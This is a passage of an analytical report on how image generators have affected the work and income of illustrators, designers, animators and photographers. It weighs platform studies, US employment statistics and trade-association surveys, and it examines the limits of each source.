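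The 15 per cent of illustrators most exposed to AI changed what they posted. The descriptive tags most popular with AI users fell by about two percentage points, from about a fifth of these illustrators' tags. The average number of series they drew from each month rose by 0.06, equivalent to one illustrator in 17 adding a series. Both changes are small compared with the loss of bookmarks. The shift resembles the stock artists' retreat into niches and has the same drawback, which is that AI users can follow.

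### Competition and protest

An artist may post less because AI images take her audience or because she doesn't want a company to train its software on her pictures. The reason matters for conclusions about employment, because an illustrator who has withdrawn her work from one website may still be drawing and selling as much as before.

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found a case that looks mostly like artists withdrawing from a site. On 11 November 2022 the art website DeviantArt launched its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default included every artwork on the site in the training data. It reversed the default two days later, but many artists had already protested, deleted their accounts or stopped posting. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had been available for months without causing a comparable reaction there.

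Lin compared 4,388 digital artists who did not use AI with 559 craft artists, such as jewellers and doll makers, whose physical objects a generator can't produce. The digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works on DeviantArt after the launch. A different method gave a fall of 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. All the artists had appeared in the site's daily selection of featured work, so they were more successful than the average user.

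Lin then followed 1,467 artists who also had professional accounts on Instagram. The digital artists in this group published about 24 per cent less on DeviantArt, relative to the craft artists, but their posting on Instagram did not change significantly. Lin concludes that they were still producing as much but had stopped sharing some of it on DeviantArt. This is the most likely explanation, but the estimated change on Instagram was −6 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly −18 to +8 per cent, so a moderate fall in production is also possible.

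Lin found that about 11 per cent of the DeviantArt artists had used AI, compared with under 0.5 per cent on Pixiv, at least partly because the studies used different definitions. Lin counted anyone who had posted a single AI-tagged work by the end of 2023, whereas Kim and colleagues counted illustrators whose posts were mostly AI in the first six months. Established artists on DeviantArt who adopted AI published 55 to 60 per cent more, but they chose to adopt it, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase.

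Photographers provide an even clearer case of withdrawal. Lin summarises a study by Peukert and colleagues of a stock image website that released 25,000 of its pictures as a dataset for AI research. Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset cut their new uploads by 40 per cent and were more likely to leave the site. Professional and more popular photographers reacted most strongly. The release allowed other people to train software on the photographers' work, but it put no AI images on sale next to it.

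NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) describes research by Huang, Fu and Ghose on two art platforms. Creators became less active on the one that introduced an AI image tool and more active on the one that banned AI art. Competition from AI images could explain both changes, since the tool would add rival pictures and the ban would remove them. But according to Lin, uploads to the first platform stayed low even after it withdrew the tool, which suggests that artists had stopped trusting the platform.

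Protest and competition probably both contributed to the fall on Pixiv. Nieman Lab reports that the slogan "No AI Learning" had spread through Japanese Twitter before NovelAI's launch, and that rumours then circulated that the new generator was simply copying human-drawn pictures from the internet. Comic artists also had reason to be angry, so comparing illustrators with them removes the effect of any protest the two groups shared. But illustrators may have been angrier, because the tool imitated their work better. A protest by artists would not by itself make viewers bookmark the artists' existing pictures less, so the drop in bookmarks is the better evidence of competition.

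The timing of the declines on the stock platform helps to separate their causes. In the six months between the announcement and the start of the policy, the number of active non-AI artists fell by about 16 per cent and their uploads by 14 per cent. More than two thirds of the eventual fall in both came before the platform formally opened to AI sellers. Sales, by contrast, fell by 13 per cent after the announcement and by 32 per cent once the policy was in force.

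It seems that many artists left because they expected new competition, and that those who stayed then lost sales to it. Artists who left early may have done so for commercial reasons rather than in protest. One contributor to a sellers' forum, for example, asked "how can we compete?" Some buyers may also have started to generate their own pictures in those months. The timing is approximate because Goldberg and Lam had to estimate most upload dates from the images' serial numbers.

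### From uploads and sales to jobs

Upload and sales figures don't measure how many people make a living from pictures. A stock seller may be a hobbyist, two or three friends or, as Goldberg told Waikar, a firm with many photographers and tens of thousands of images, so an account that goes inactive could mean the end of a hobby or the loss of a dozen jobs. Goldberg and Lam also count active artists separately for each keyword, so someone who switches from photographing tennis balls to badminton counts as an exit from the tennis ball keyword.

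The sums in the stock study are also small. An open keyword lost about 3.5 non-AI sales a month, or $3.50 in royalties at $1 each, which comes to about $5,000 a month across all 1,445 open keywords. The platform-wide loss must be much larger, because these keywords cover less than 1 per cent of the catalogue and the data include each image only once, however often it sells. The data also leave out what older pictures still earn. For many contributors, that income may matter more than sales of this month's uploads, and these figures don't show whether it has fallen.

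Company accounts don't make clear whether AI has reduced image licensing. Kaptur's *A Market on the Brink* reports that creative revenue at the picture agency Getty Images fell by 4.5 per cent in 2024, while total revenue at its competitor Shutterstock rose by 7 per cent to $935.3 million. But Shutterstock had bought another company, Envato, and earned $104 million from AI content licensing, so its growth doesn't show that customers licensed more pictures. Neither company explicitly blamed AI for any losses.

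The studies also don't show what buyers would have done without the extra images. Some new stock sales may be to bloggers who would otherwise have used no picture, in which case no illustrator loses income. Others may replace freelance commissions. If a magazine licenses a $3 AI image instead of paying £240 for a spot illustration, the stock platform's data includes the sale but not the illustrator's lost fee.

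## Payroll and household statistics

Lost uploads and sales do not necessarily mean lost jobs, which official statistics measure directly. In the United States, the number of graphic designers on company payrolls barely changed between May 2023 and May 2024, then fell by 7.7 per cent in the following year. The main academic study of artists' employment found no clear harm, but it covers only the period up to 2024. The later fall is documented, but it is much harder to establish whether AI caused it.

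### Who the statistics count

The US government asks employers how many people they have on the payroll in each occupation, and separately asks households what work their members do. The employer survey, Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, leaves out the self-employed. Household surveys include them, but reach few people in a trade as small as illustration. They also usually classify each person by one main job, so an illustrator who earns most of her living from teaching counts as a teacher.

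In some image trades, most people are self-employed. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles government figures, shows that payrolls in May 2025 included 11,220 fine artists, a category that includes illustrators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 28,900 when it adds the self-employed, so the payroll figure leaves out about three in five. Most animators are also missing from payrolls. The bureau's *Special Effects Artists and Animators* gives 51,900 jobs in 2025, but only 19,970 were on payrolls that May. Most graphic designers, however, were on payrolls, which covered about four fifths of the total in 2024.

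Payroll figures are a fair guide to designers' jobs but a poor one to illustrators', because a loss of freelance contracts like the one on Upwork would hardly change the figures.

### No clear loss up to 2024

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), since published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, examines whether American artists in occupations more exposed to AI fared worse after ChatGPT's release than artists in less exposed ones. It combines employment and wage data from the employer survey for 2017 to 2024 with two other sources. The American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, provides the earnings and hours of individual artists, including freelancers. The Gallup Workplace Panel provides data on who used AI between 2023 and 2025, and for what.

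He used an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that estimates the gap between the two groups separately for each year. Harm from AI should therefore appear as a break after 2022.

Earnings showed no such break. In the employer survey, the estimates for more exposed occupations were slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the household survey, earnings in those occupations rose modestly in 2023, but part of the gain faded in 2024. Some versions of the analysis found weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023, and others did not. Makridis told the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* that "the standard errors were high", so his results are consistent with either a moderate loss or a moderate gain.

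Hours changed more clearly. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article by Makridis for the polling company Gallup, reports that hours in the more exposed occupations rose from 2022 and stayed up through 2024. If hours stayed up while the gain in earnings faded, these artists may have been earning less per hour by 2024. The extra time could have gone into larger projects or more rounds of unpaid revision, which a household survey can't distinguish.

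The timing is a reason not to attribute the whole change in hours to ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and the survey asks people about the previous 12 months, so almost none of the answers from 2022 can reflect its use. Image generators came out that spring and summer, but few people used them for most of the period.

In the Gallup panel, about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists were more likely than other workers to use it to generate ideas, and they also used it to automate small tasks and gather information. Makridis concludes that AI had changed artists' tasks more than it had harmed their jobs. That is a reasonable summary of how artists use AI, but displacement often starts with the client. If a magazine editor generates a picture instead of commissioning one, the panel would not record this as a change in artists'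 AI use, because the editor isn't an artist.

### An index built for language models

The exposure index that Makridis used, published in 2024, rates tasks for large language models, not for image generators. His article gives these scores:

| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors, disc jockeys | About 0.50 |
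| Craft artists, choreographers | 0.27–0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

An index that measures exposure to AI by language tasks may rank illustrators below art directors, even though image generators are a greater threat to illustrators. A language model can draft an art director's emails, schedules and briefs. In 2023 it was much less useful to illustrators, who mainly draw and whose most direct competitor was the image generator Midjourney.

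Misranking one trade's exposure to AI can hide a loss or even make it look like a gain. If the index puts illustrators in the less exposed group and image generators cut illustrators' earnings by 10 per cent, that group's average falls and the more exposed group appears to have gained from AI.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced categories that rank occupations by their exposure to AI, and these have the same weakness. According to TechInformed, the bureau used five sources. Three estimate what AI could do, and two record what people do with Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Neither product is primarily an image generator.

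The comparison group is also a problem. Dancers and actors have the lowest exposure scores, and the pandemic closed their workplaces in 2020. When theatres reopened, their employment recovered for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make growth in the more exposed occupations look weak. In 2023, American actors went on strike for nearly four months. The strike would lower earnings in the less exposed group for one year, which might be why the more exposed group gained in 2023 and then lost part of the gain. It also stopped work for directors and some animators, so its net effect is uncertain. With few artistic occupations to compare, events like these can easily outweigh a small effect of AI.

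### Designers and animators on payrolls

Counts for single occupations don't need an exposure index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 212,720 graphic designers on payrolls in May 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives the matching figure for animators. Adobe's compilation has the later counts:

| On payrolls | May 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change, 2023–25 |
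|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 212,720 | 214,260 | 197,830 | −7% |
| Special effects artists and animators | 29,940 | – | 19,970 | −33% |

The entire decline in designers' employment came in the last year, when employers cut 16,430 jobs. Makridis's data end in 2024, so they do not include it.

Sampling error is too small to explain the fall in the number of designers, since the standard error of the 2023 count was 0.7 per cent. However, the survey pools employers' answers over three years, so one-year changes are less exact than they look. Some employers may also have given designers new titles. Web and digital interface designers are counted as a separate occupation, so a designer who switches from brochures to apps moves from one count to the other without losing a job.

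A general slump in hiring does not explain the fall in graphic designers' employment either. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that total US employment grew by 0.8 per cent over the same 12 months. Gizmodo's *American Jobs With AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear* lists graphic designers among the 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics said in 2024 it expected AI to affect. Designers did considerably worse than the group as a whole, which lost 0.2 per cent of its jobs, or 1.6 per cent without medical secretaries, whose numbers grew with the healthcare boom. Even customer service representatives, the most widely reported case, lost only 4.8 per cent.

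Designers' median wage rose by 2.7 per cent over the year, roughly in line with inflation. This is weak evidence of demand for designers, because the median also rises if employers cut junior posts first.

The number of animators on payrolls fell by about 10,000, or a third, in two years, but this estimate is rough. The 2023 count had a standard error of 5.8 per cent, so the true number that year was probably between 26,500 and 33,300. Part of the loss surely comes from the slump in film-making. About 41 per cent of salaried animators worked in film and video in 2023, so if that industry had cut a third of its animators, it would account for about 4,000 of the lost jobs. Cuts at game and software companies, AI, or errors in the estimates could explain the other 6,000.

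### Illustrators and the official projections

No comparable series exists for illustrators alone. The median wage of fine artists on payrolls fell from $60,560 in May 2024 to $55,490 in May 2025, though Adobe warns that the sample is small. Over the decade from 2015, their median wage lost 12.1 per cent of its purchasing power, the steepest fall among the nine creative occupations in the compilation. Most of the loss came after a peak around 2021, which is consistent with competition from image generators but also with the high inflation of those years.

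Every year the bureau projects employment ten years ahead, from a new base count that includes the self-employed. The last two rounds look like this:

| | 2024 | Projected 2034 | 2025 | Projected 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special effects artists and animators | 57,100 | 58,000 | 51,900 | 51,800 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 26,500 | 26,200 | 28,900 | 28,000 |

In the earlier round of projections, the bureau expected animators to gain 900 jobs in ten years, but by the next base year they had lost 5,200 jobs. The bureau now expects demand from games, film and television to keep the number of jobs roughly level, although AI may dampen demand for animators by speeding up some tasks.

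Projections for graphic designers have also been too optimistic so far. O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends* gives the 2022 national projection, in which employment would grow from 270,900 to 279,800 over ten years. By 2024 it had fallen to 265,900, and the bureau projected 271,500 for 2034.

The number of fine artists, by contrast, rose by 2,400 from 2024 to 2025. Only 11,220 of the 28,900 are on payrolls, so much of the increase may be in self-employment. The increase doesn't necessarily mean more paid work, since a self-employed illustrator with only two clients is still counted. A change of this size could also be due to chance, because the household samples are small.

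The bureau projects that employment in this category will fall 3 per cent by 2035. It expects collectors and museums to support demand for fine art, and AI images to reduce the employment of illustrators, so the percentage fall would be larger for illustrators alone. For example, if a third of the category are illustrators and the number of painters and sculptors doesn't change, a loss of 800 jobs would be about 8 per cent of illustrators. The loss would be greater if the number of painters grew.

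The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media will together grow by 1.5 per cent by 2035, compared with 3.5 per cent for all jobs (*Employment Projections*, 2026).

### Losses across the creative industries

The most widely quoted figure on creative jobs is a count by industry from *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, an article in an economics newsletter. Politano (2026) found that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the last year. Comparable losses had occurred only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Every part of the digital arts was losing jobs, while in-person entertainment was still growing.

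Film and sound recording accounted for nearly half of the job losses, and written publishing lost more than 70,000 jobs. Together they made up roughly four fifths of the total. Publishing had been shrinking for decades as newspapers and magazines closed. Politano considers the downturn in graphic design, broadcasting and streaming more unusual, because employment there had been fairly stable.

He names three other possible causes: consolidation in Hollywood, the offshoring of production, and the loss of audiences to social media creators. He also notes that media companies have reasons to keep quiet about using AI, since they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. His best evidence for AI as a cause is the contrast between digital and in-person work.

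However, that contrast can't separate the effects of AI from those of social media. Watching videos on a phone replaces a television programme more readily than a concert, so social media would also hurt digital producers and spare live ones. Live entertainment was also still recovering from the pandemic for part of the period, which would have widened the gap even without image generators.

The steady pace of the losses also casts doubt on AI as the main cause. Losses have stayed at around 50,000 a year, although AI tools improved enormously over those four years and many more people now use them. If AI had been the main cause throughout, the losses should have grown. An older cause, such as the move from cinema and cable television to streaming, fits a steady loss better. The steady pace could also mean that AI has taken over as other causes faded, and Politano does see some acceleration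 in recent months.

Two days after Politano's article appeared, the news site Futurism reported it under the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*. The headline attributes the whole loss to AI, but the article beneath it also blames a generally weak labour market (Wilkins, 2026). Politano calls AI's exact share of the loss extremely difficult to prove and does not estimate it.

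### How both findings can hold

Makridis and Politano counted different people, in different years, against different baselines:

| | Makridis | Politano |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017–2024 | Four years to 2026 |
| People counted | Artists, in whatever industry they work | All staff of creative companies |
| Self-employed | In the household data | Left out |
| Baseline | Less exposed artists | The same industries four years earlier |
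| Result | No clear fall in earnings, mixed results for employment | More than 200,000 jobs lost |

The choice of baseline alone could produce the disagreement. If a slump cut a film industry's 1,000 animators and 1,000 actors to 800 each, a count like Politano's would show 400 lost jobs. A comparison like Makridis's would show no effect, because the more exposed animators did no worse than the less exposed actors. Both results would be correct, but the comparison excludes causes that hit both groups equally, and those may account for most of Hollywood's job losses.

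Industry totals also consist mostly of people who don't do illustration or design, such as camera crews, accountants and drivers at film companies. In May 2023, animators and graphic designers together held fewer than 4 per cent of jobs in film and video, and graphic designers held about 4 per cent of those at newspaper, magazine and book publishers. If every occupation had lost jobs at the same rate, designers and animators would have held only about 6,500 of the 170,000 or so jobs lost in film and publishing.

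Most designers work outside film and publishing. Their largest employers are design studios and advertising agencies, with about 24,000 designers each in 2023, followed by printing companies. Film and publishing together employed about 14,450. Even if all of those designers had lost their jobs, that would be fewer than the 16,430 jobs that disappeared from payrolls in the year to May 2025. Hollywood mergers and the decline of newspapers therefore cannot explain all of the lost jobs, and probably explain few of them.

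That makes AI a more likely cause of the fall but doesn't prove it. Companies may also have cut their advertising, bought more design abroad, or given office staff templates that need no designer. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o only in late March 2025, weeks before the May count. If AI caused the fall, it was mainly through older, weaker tools. The May 2026 count will be the first to cover a full year of the better tools.

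### Vacancies and first jobs

Employers can shrink a department without dismissing anyone by not replacing the people who leave. Designers leave the occupation often enough for this to matter. The bureau expects about 20,000 openings a year for graphic designers between 2024 and 2034. About 560 of these come from growth, and the rest replace people who retire or change occupation. If designers on payrolls leave at the same rate as designers overall, between 15,000 and 16,000 of them leave in a typical year.

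Payrolls fell by slightly more than that in the year to May 2025. Employers could have achieved nearly all of this fall by hiring no designers. They certainly hired some, so they must also have dismissed designers, moved them to other job titles, or lost more of them than usual. In each case, people looking for a first design job would have found few openings.

Such a freeze should show up in job advertisements sooner than in payrolls. Goldman Sachs economists cited by the Daily Herald found that openings in occupations where AI is likely to replace workers had fallen below pre-pandemic levels. Openings fell more gradually where AI mainly assists workers or has little to do with the job. These figures cover many occupations besides design, and a graphic designer could belong in either group, depending on whether the employer wants someone to produce banners or to run a campaign.

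*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores each job advertisement by the tasks it lists, then averages the scores for each occupation. Two advertisements for a graphic designer can therefore receive different scores if one lists social media images and the other lists supplier meetings and print supervision. Occupations that involve creating content tend to score high, but employers may advertise either more or fewer of these jobs.

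The evidence on young workers also covers exposed occupations in general. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. In more exposed occupations, the unemployment rate of graduates rose by 0.55 percentage points. The increase was about the same in every age group, so it does not suggest that employers singled out young graduates. The paper also reports a decline among young workers without a degree, but the finding on graduates is more relevant here because most design jobs require a degree.

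In the more exposed occupations, experienced workers aged 30 to 49 worked slightly longer hours, and their real hourly earnings rose by about 3 per cent. Neither hours nor earnings changed significantly for workers under 30. This is consistent with an art director generating her own rough ideas and no longer needing an assistant, but the estimate for young workers' pay is too imprecise to rule out a similar gain.

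The paper also shows that average pay can be misleading. Average real hourly earnings in exposed occupations rose by about 2 per cent, but the increase disappeared once the analysis accounted for workers' characteristics. The average rose because the mix of people in work had changed, while similar workers earned no more than before. The same could be true of the modest rise in artists' earnings that Makridis found in 2023.

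Unemployment figures are least informative about the people most likely to suffer from a hiring freeze. The Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a laid-off designer counts as an unemployed designer. A design graduate who has never had a job has no occupation to record, and if she works in a café while looking for design work, the survey counts her as an employed café worker.

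## Surveys of illustrators, designers and the people who hire them

Official statistics miss most lost freelance commissions, so trade associations ask illustrators whether clients have replaced them with an image generator. In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, 46 per cent of 549 illustrators said they had lost work because a client chose to use AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. This is good evidence that clients are replacing some commissions with AI, but much weaker evidence about how many illustrators still make a living, because someone who has lost one commission counts the same as someone who has lost them all.

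### Lost commissions in Britain

According to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an account of the British survey in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, more than half of the respondents had earned less from illustration over the previous 12 months. For 22 per cent, that income had fallen by more than half. Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half put the year's loss at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. At typical British fees, £2,500 is about the pay for three adult novel covers.

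More illustrators reported a drop in income than reported losing work to AI, so at least some incomes fell for other reasons, or because clients paid less for the same commissions. In its report, the association warns against blaming AI for all of the trade's difficulties and also cites a weak economy and long-standing pressure on creative budgets.

The share of illustrators who said they had lost work rose from 32 to 46 per cent, which implies that losses accelerated if the two samples are comparable. The question apparently had no time limit, so an illustrator who lost a job in 2023 would answer yes every year afterwards, and the share would rise even if clients were replacing illustrators at a steady or slowing pace. But a rise of this size would mean that about a fifth of the illustrators who had not lost work by 2025 lost some in the following year. In the three years or so before that,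 a rate of about 12 per cent a year would have been enough to reach 32 per cent.

The samples may not be comparable, however. Among respondents who said they belonged to a marginalised group, 60 per cent had lost work to AI, against 36 per cent of the others. The overall figure of 46 per cent therefore implies that about 42 per cent of respondents placed themselves in a marginalised group. If only 20 per cent had done so, the same loss rates would have given an overall figure of 41 per cent. A change in who replied could explain several points of the 14-point increase, but probably not all of it.

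### Why photographers report 58 per cent and Japanese artists 12

The Association of Photographers, another British trade body, reported an even higher figure. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 of the association's 3,000 members answered a survey in January 2026, and 58 per cent of them had lost work to AI. Yet respondents also reported a 10 per cent rise in income over the year.

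Both results can be true. A photographer who loses a product shoot to an image generator may fill the day with portraits and lose no income. The members whose incomes fell most may also have left the association, which would remove them from the average.

Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that the average loss members of the Association of Photographers attributed to AI rose by 142 per cent, from about £14,400 to £34,900. The association's press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), wrongly describes income as "down by 142%", which is impossible for ordinary earnings.

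A reported 65 per cent fall in the number of commissioned images that members licensed is also doubtful. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives totals of roughly 1.8 million images in 2025 and 628,000 in 2026, which differ by 65 per cent. The average per person fell by less, from 10,500 to 4,800, or 54 per cent. Dividing each total by its average suggests that about 170 people answered the question in 2025 and 130 in 2026, in which case part of the fall in the total would reflect fewer answers.

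The Freelance League of Japan's survey was the largest, with 24,991 replies, and produced the lowest figure for lost income. Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”* reports that 54 per cent of the replies came from illustrators and 15 per cent from manga artists. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12 per cent of respondents had lost income to AI over the past year. Some 9.3 per cent lost between 10 and 50 per cent of their income, and 2.7 per cent lost more than half.

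In a Japanese survey of about 300 visual creators by the Nikkei newspaper and the Freelance Association, 22 per cent said AI had reduced their income in the past year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. The main reason was fewer orders from companies.

| Survey | Replies | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Photographers | About 600 | Lost commissioned work to AI | 58% |
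| Association of Illustrators | 549 | Lost work because a client used AI | 46% |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association | About 300 | Income fell in the past year because of AI | 22% |
| Freelance League of Japan | 24,991 | Income fell in the past year because of AI | 12% |

Much of the gap between the British and Japanese results comes from the different questions the surveys asked. Suppose an illustrator has 20 equally paid commissions a year and loses one to an image generator. She would belong in the British 46 per cent, who have lost work to AI. But her income would fall by only 5 per cent, or not at all if she found a replacement client, and the League's 12 per cent includes only people who lost at least 10 per cent of their income.

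The Nikkei figure has no reported minimum loss, so it may include smaller losses, which could also help explain why the two Japanese surveys differ. The League's inclusion of writers and others who don't draw can explain at most part of the difference. People who draw made up 71 per cent of its respondents, so even if every loss had fallen on them, only about 17 per cent of them would have lost income.

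Both kinds of question also depend on what respondents know and remember. An illustrator learns that she lost a commission to AI only if the client tells her or she later sees the generated picture. If a magazine that has never hired her generates a picture instead of looking for an illustrator, she has no loss to report. But she may also blame AI when a regular client stops contacting her because it has run out of money. A question about income is even harder to answer, because she has to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that year.

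Questions about fear produce much higher figures than questions about losses. In the League's survey, 88.6 per cent saw AI as a threat to their livelihood, more than seven times the share who had lost income to it. The Japan Times (2023) reported on a survey of nearly 27,000 Japanese creators in which 58.5 per cent worried about losing their jobs. These fears may prove justified, but the figures don't show how many people have lost work.

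### Who replies

Even a well-worded question can give a misleading answer if people who have lost work are keener to reply. The photographers' survey shows how much this could matter, because both the membership and the approximate number of replies are known. Of 600 respondents, 58 per cent, or 348, had lost work. The share among all 3,000 members depends on how likely each group was to respond:

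| Likelihood of replying if a member had lost work | Reply rate, lost work | Reply rate, others | Share of all members who lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of others | 16% | 32% | 73% |
| Same as others | 20% | 20% | 58% |
| Twice that of others | 28% | 14% | 41% |
| Three times that of others | 37% | 12% | 32% |
| Five times that of others | 54% | 11% | 22% |

Every row would produce the same headline figure of 58 per cent. A threefold difference in response rates is plausible for a survey about copyright and AI, and would mean that about a third of the members had lost work. The survey could also understate the share who lost work if the worst-affected photographers had stopped answering the association's emails.

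Estimates of total losses are even less reliable. PhotoWorkout gives £104.7 million for the whole membership, which is the average loss of £34,900 multiplied by 3,000 members. But the members include students, agents and college courses as well as photographers. If the average covers only people who had lost work, the 348 respondents lost about £12 million in total. The total for the membership could be anywhere between these two figures.

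The Association of Illustrators used an open link for its survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, and asked readers to share it with other illustrators, agents, educators and graduates, so nobody knows how many people saw it or what share of them responded. The association told readers that their answers would support campaigning and talks with government. Before the questions began, it also mentioned lower fees, shorter deadlines and AI images in the commissioning process, which may have prompted people to remember such cases. But it explicitly invited replies from illustrators whom AI had not affected.

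Bias of this kind distorts a trend less than a level if it stays roughly constant. A change in who replied could explain the illustrators' entire rise from 32 to 46 per cent only if the response rate of those who had lost work, relative to that of the others, had grown to about 1.8 times what it was in 2025. That could happen in a year of heavy campaigning, but it would be a large shift.

The photographers' trend is harder to believe. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* reports that the share of photographers who had lost work rose from 30 per cent in September 2024 to 58 per cent in February 2025, and was still 58 per cent in January 2026. It is unlikely that clients replaced so many photographers in five months and then almost no more for a year. At least part of the jump seems more likely to have come from a change in who replied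 or in how the question was worded.

Surveys of verified professionals can also be biased by who chooses to respond. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, most of whom had to provide evidence of their work, such as a portfolio. About three quarters made their living mainly from art. But the researchers recruited 343 of them online, starting from the first author's social network, and presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace. Of the respondents, 99 per cent disliked generative AI and 85 per cent never used it for work. The researchers acknowledge that people with strong negative views may be over-represented.

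Adobe (2026) got very different results. It placed 41 per cent of the creatives it surveyed in a "pragmatic middle". Most of this group used AI at least weekly, and 86 per cent of the group said AI had been positive for their work. Adobe sells AI image tools, so it benefits from evidence that creatives like them. Neither sample reliably shows how illustrators in general feel about AI.

### AI images in the brief, and redrawing as paid work

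Surveys are more useful for showing that a practice exists and is common. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 62 per cent of respondents had received AI images in a brief or a mood board, a set of pictures a client uses to convey a look. Of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 45 per cent encountered AI images in their work every day and another 25 per cent every week. One 3D artist who did not use image generators still had to work from pictures clients generated.

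A client who supplies a generated rough might ask for a discount of, say, £200 on an £800 cover. That is 25 per cent, the same share of the fee that a client owes for rejecting artwork at the first stage. But the rough may not save the illustrator much time. If it has an impossible pose or the wrong proportions for the cover, she has to work out what the client likes about it and design something that can be printed.

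Many illustrators reported pressure on fees and deadlines. In the British survey, 31 per cent had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and clients had asked 27 per cent to deliver faster. Jiang and colleagues found that expected turnaround had become shorter for 33 per cent of respondents but had not changed for 65 per cent. Since their sample leaned heavily towards people who disliked AI, this suggests that shorter deadlines were far from universal.

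Clients had also asked 36 per cent of the British respondents to copy, alter or redraw AI images. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, says these illustrators were hired to copy AI art, whereas 新京报 reports only that clients asked them to do it. Some may have refused, but Corrêa de Brito reports that comic artists had both lost opportunities to AI and taken paid work redrawing or refining its pictures.

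Whether redrawing makes up for lost commissions depends on what it replaces. Suppose a client who used to order ten pictures from an illustrator at £250 each now generates all ten and pays her £100 each to correct six of them. Her income from this client has dropped from £2,500 to £600. If the £100 instead comes from a self-published novelist who could never afford to commission a whole cover, it is extra income.

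The survey results do not separate these cases or include the fees and hours for redrawing. Redrawing can take many hours, as it did for Kawa's Midjourney picture book, so a fixed fee for a "nearly finished" picture could pay very little per hour.

AI has also created some unpaid work. One artist in the study by Jiang and colleagues recorded most of the creative process to prove that the pictures were not AI-generated, and others feared being falsely accused of using AI. Recording the process takes time but adds nothing to what the client receives.

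### Employers, clients and software companies

About a third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had superiors or clients who encouraged AI use, about a third had superiors or clients who discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Employers more often encouraged it because they expected efficiency gains. Freelancers' clients more often discouraged it because of concerns about copyright, quality and reputation. One illustrator said that publishing clients strictly enforced a ban while advertising clients were more relaxed, a difference between markets that an average for all illustration would not show.

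These are artists' accounts of what buyers want. D&AD, a British association for design and advertising, approached senior people in the industry directly. May (2026), in *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, reports that D&AD held 197 in-depth conversations across 30 countries and analysed more than 10,000 entries for its awards. Foley (2026), in *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*, summarises the conclusion as a warning that the industry is cutting things AI cannot replace.

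D&AD's *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026) draws on conversations with 197 selected leaders, including lecturers and strategists who may not hire illustrators. The conversations can reveal why a creative director regrets losing a junior team, but a selected group of this size can't show how many teams have lost staff. Shutterstock Studios, part of a company that sells images and production services, sponsored the report. D&AD runs awards for creative work and has its own reasons to stress the value of human skill.

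Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which many arts firms expected AI to reduce their need for labour. Such forecasts are similarly limited as evidence, because an employer who expects to need fewer designers may still have the same number a year later. General enthusiasm for AI is even weaker evidence. Corrêa de Brito cites a survey in which 89.2 per cent of companies encouraged experiments with AI, but a company can encourage its accountants to try a chatbot and still commission as many illustrations as before.

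Envato, a Shutterstock company that sells design templates and stock content, surveyed 1,033 creatives about what they gained from the tools. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports that 58 per cent used AI every day, more than half did not tell clients, and only one in four reported any financial benefit. Envato sells to these users, so it has an interest in reporting high use but little reason to exaggerate how few of them profit. This makes the finding on financial benefit more persuasive than the one on daily use.

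The low share is a little surprising, because a client who doesn't know about the tool has less reason to ask for a discount. But a designer who keeps her fee and saves ten hours earns more over the year only if she can sell those hours to another client. She may instead spend them on extra versions, learning new software, or rest.

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) draws the most optimistic conclusion, "redistribution rather than replacement". It combines a survey of 1,433 creative professionals and creators, an eleven-country study of 3,300 people training for creative work, and two sets of US job advertisements. Advertisements for creative professionals increased over six months, and more of them mentioned AI skills.

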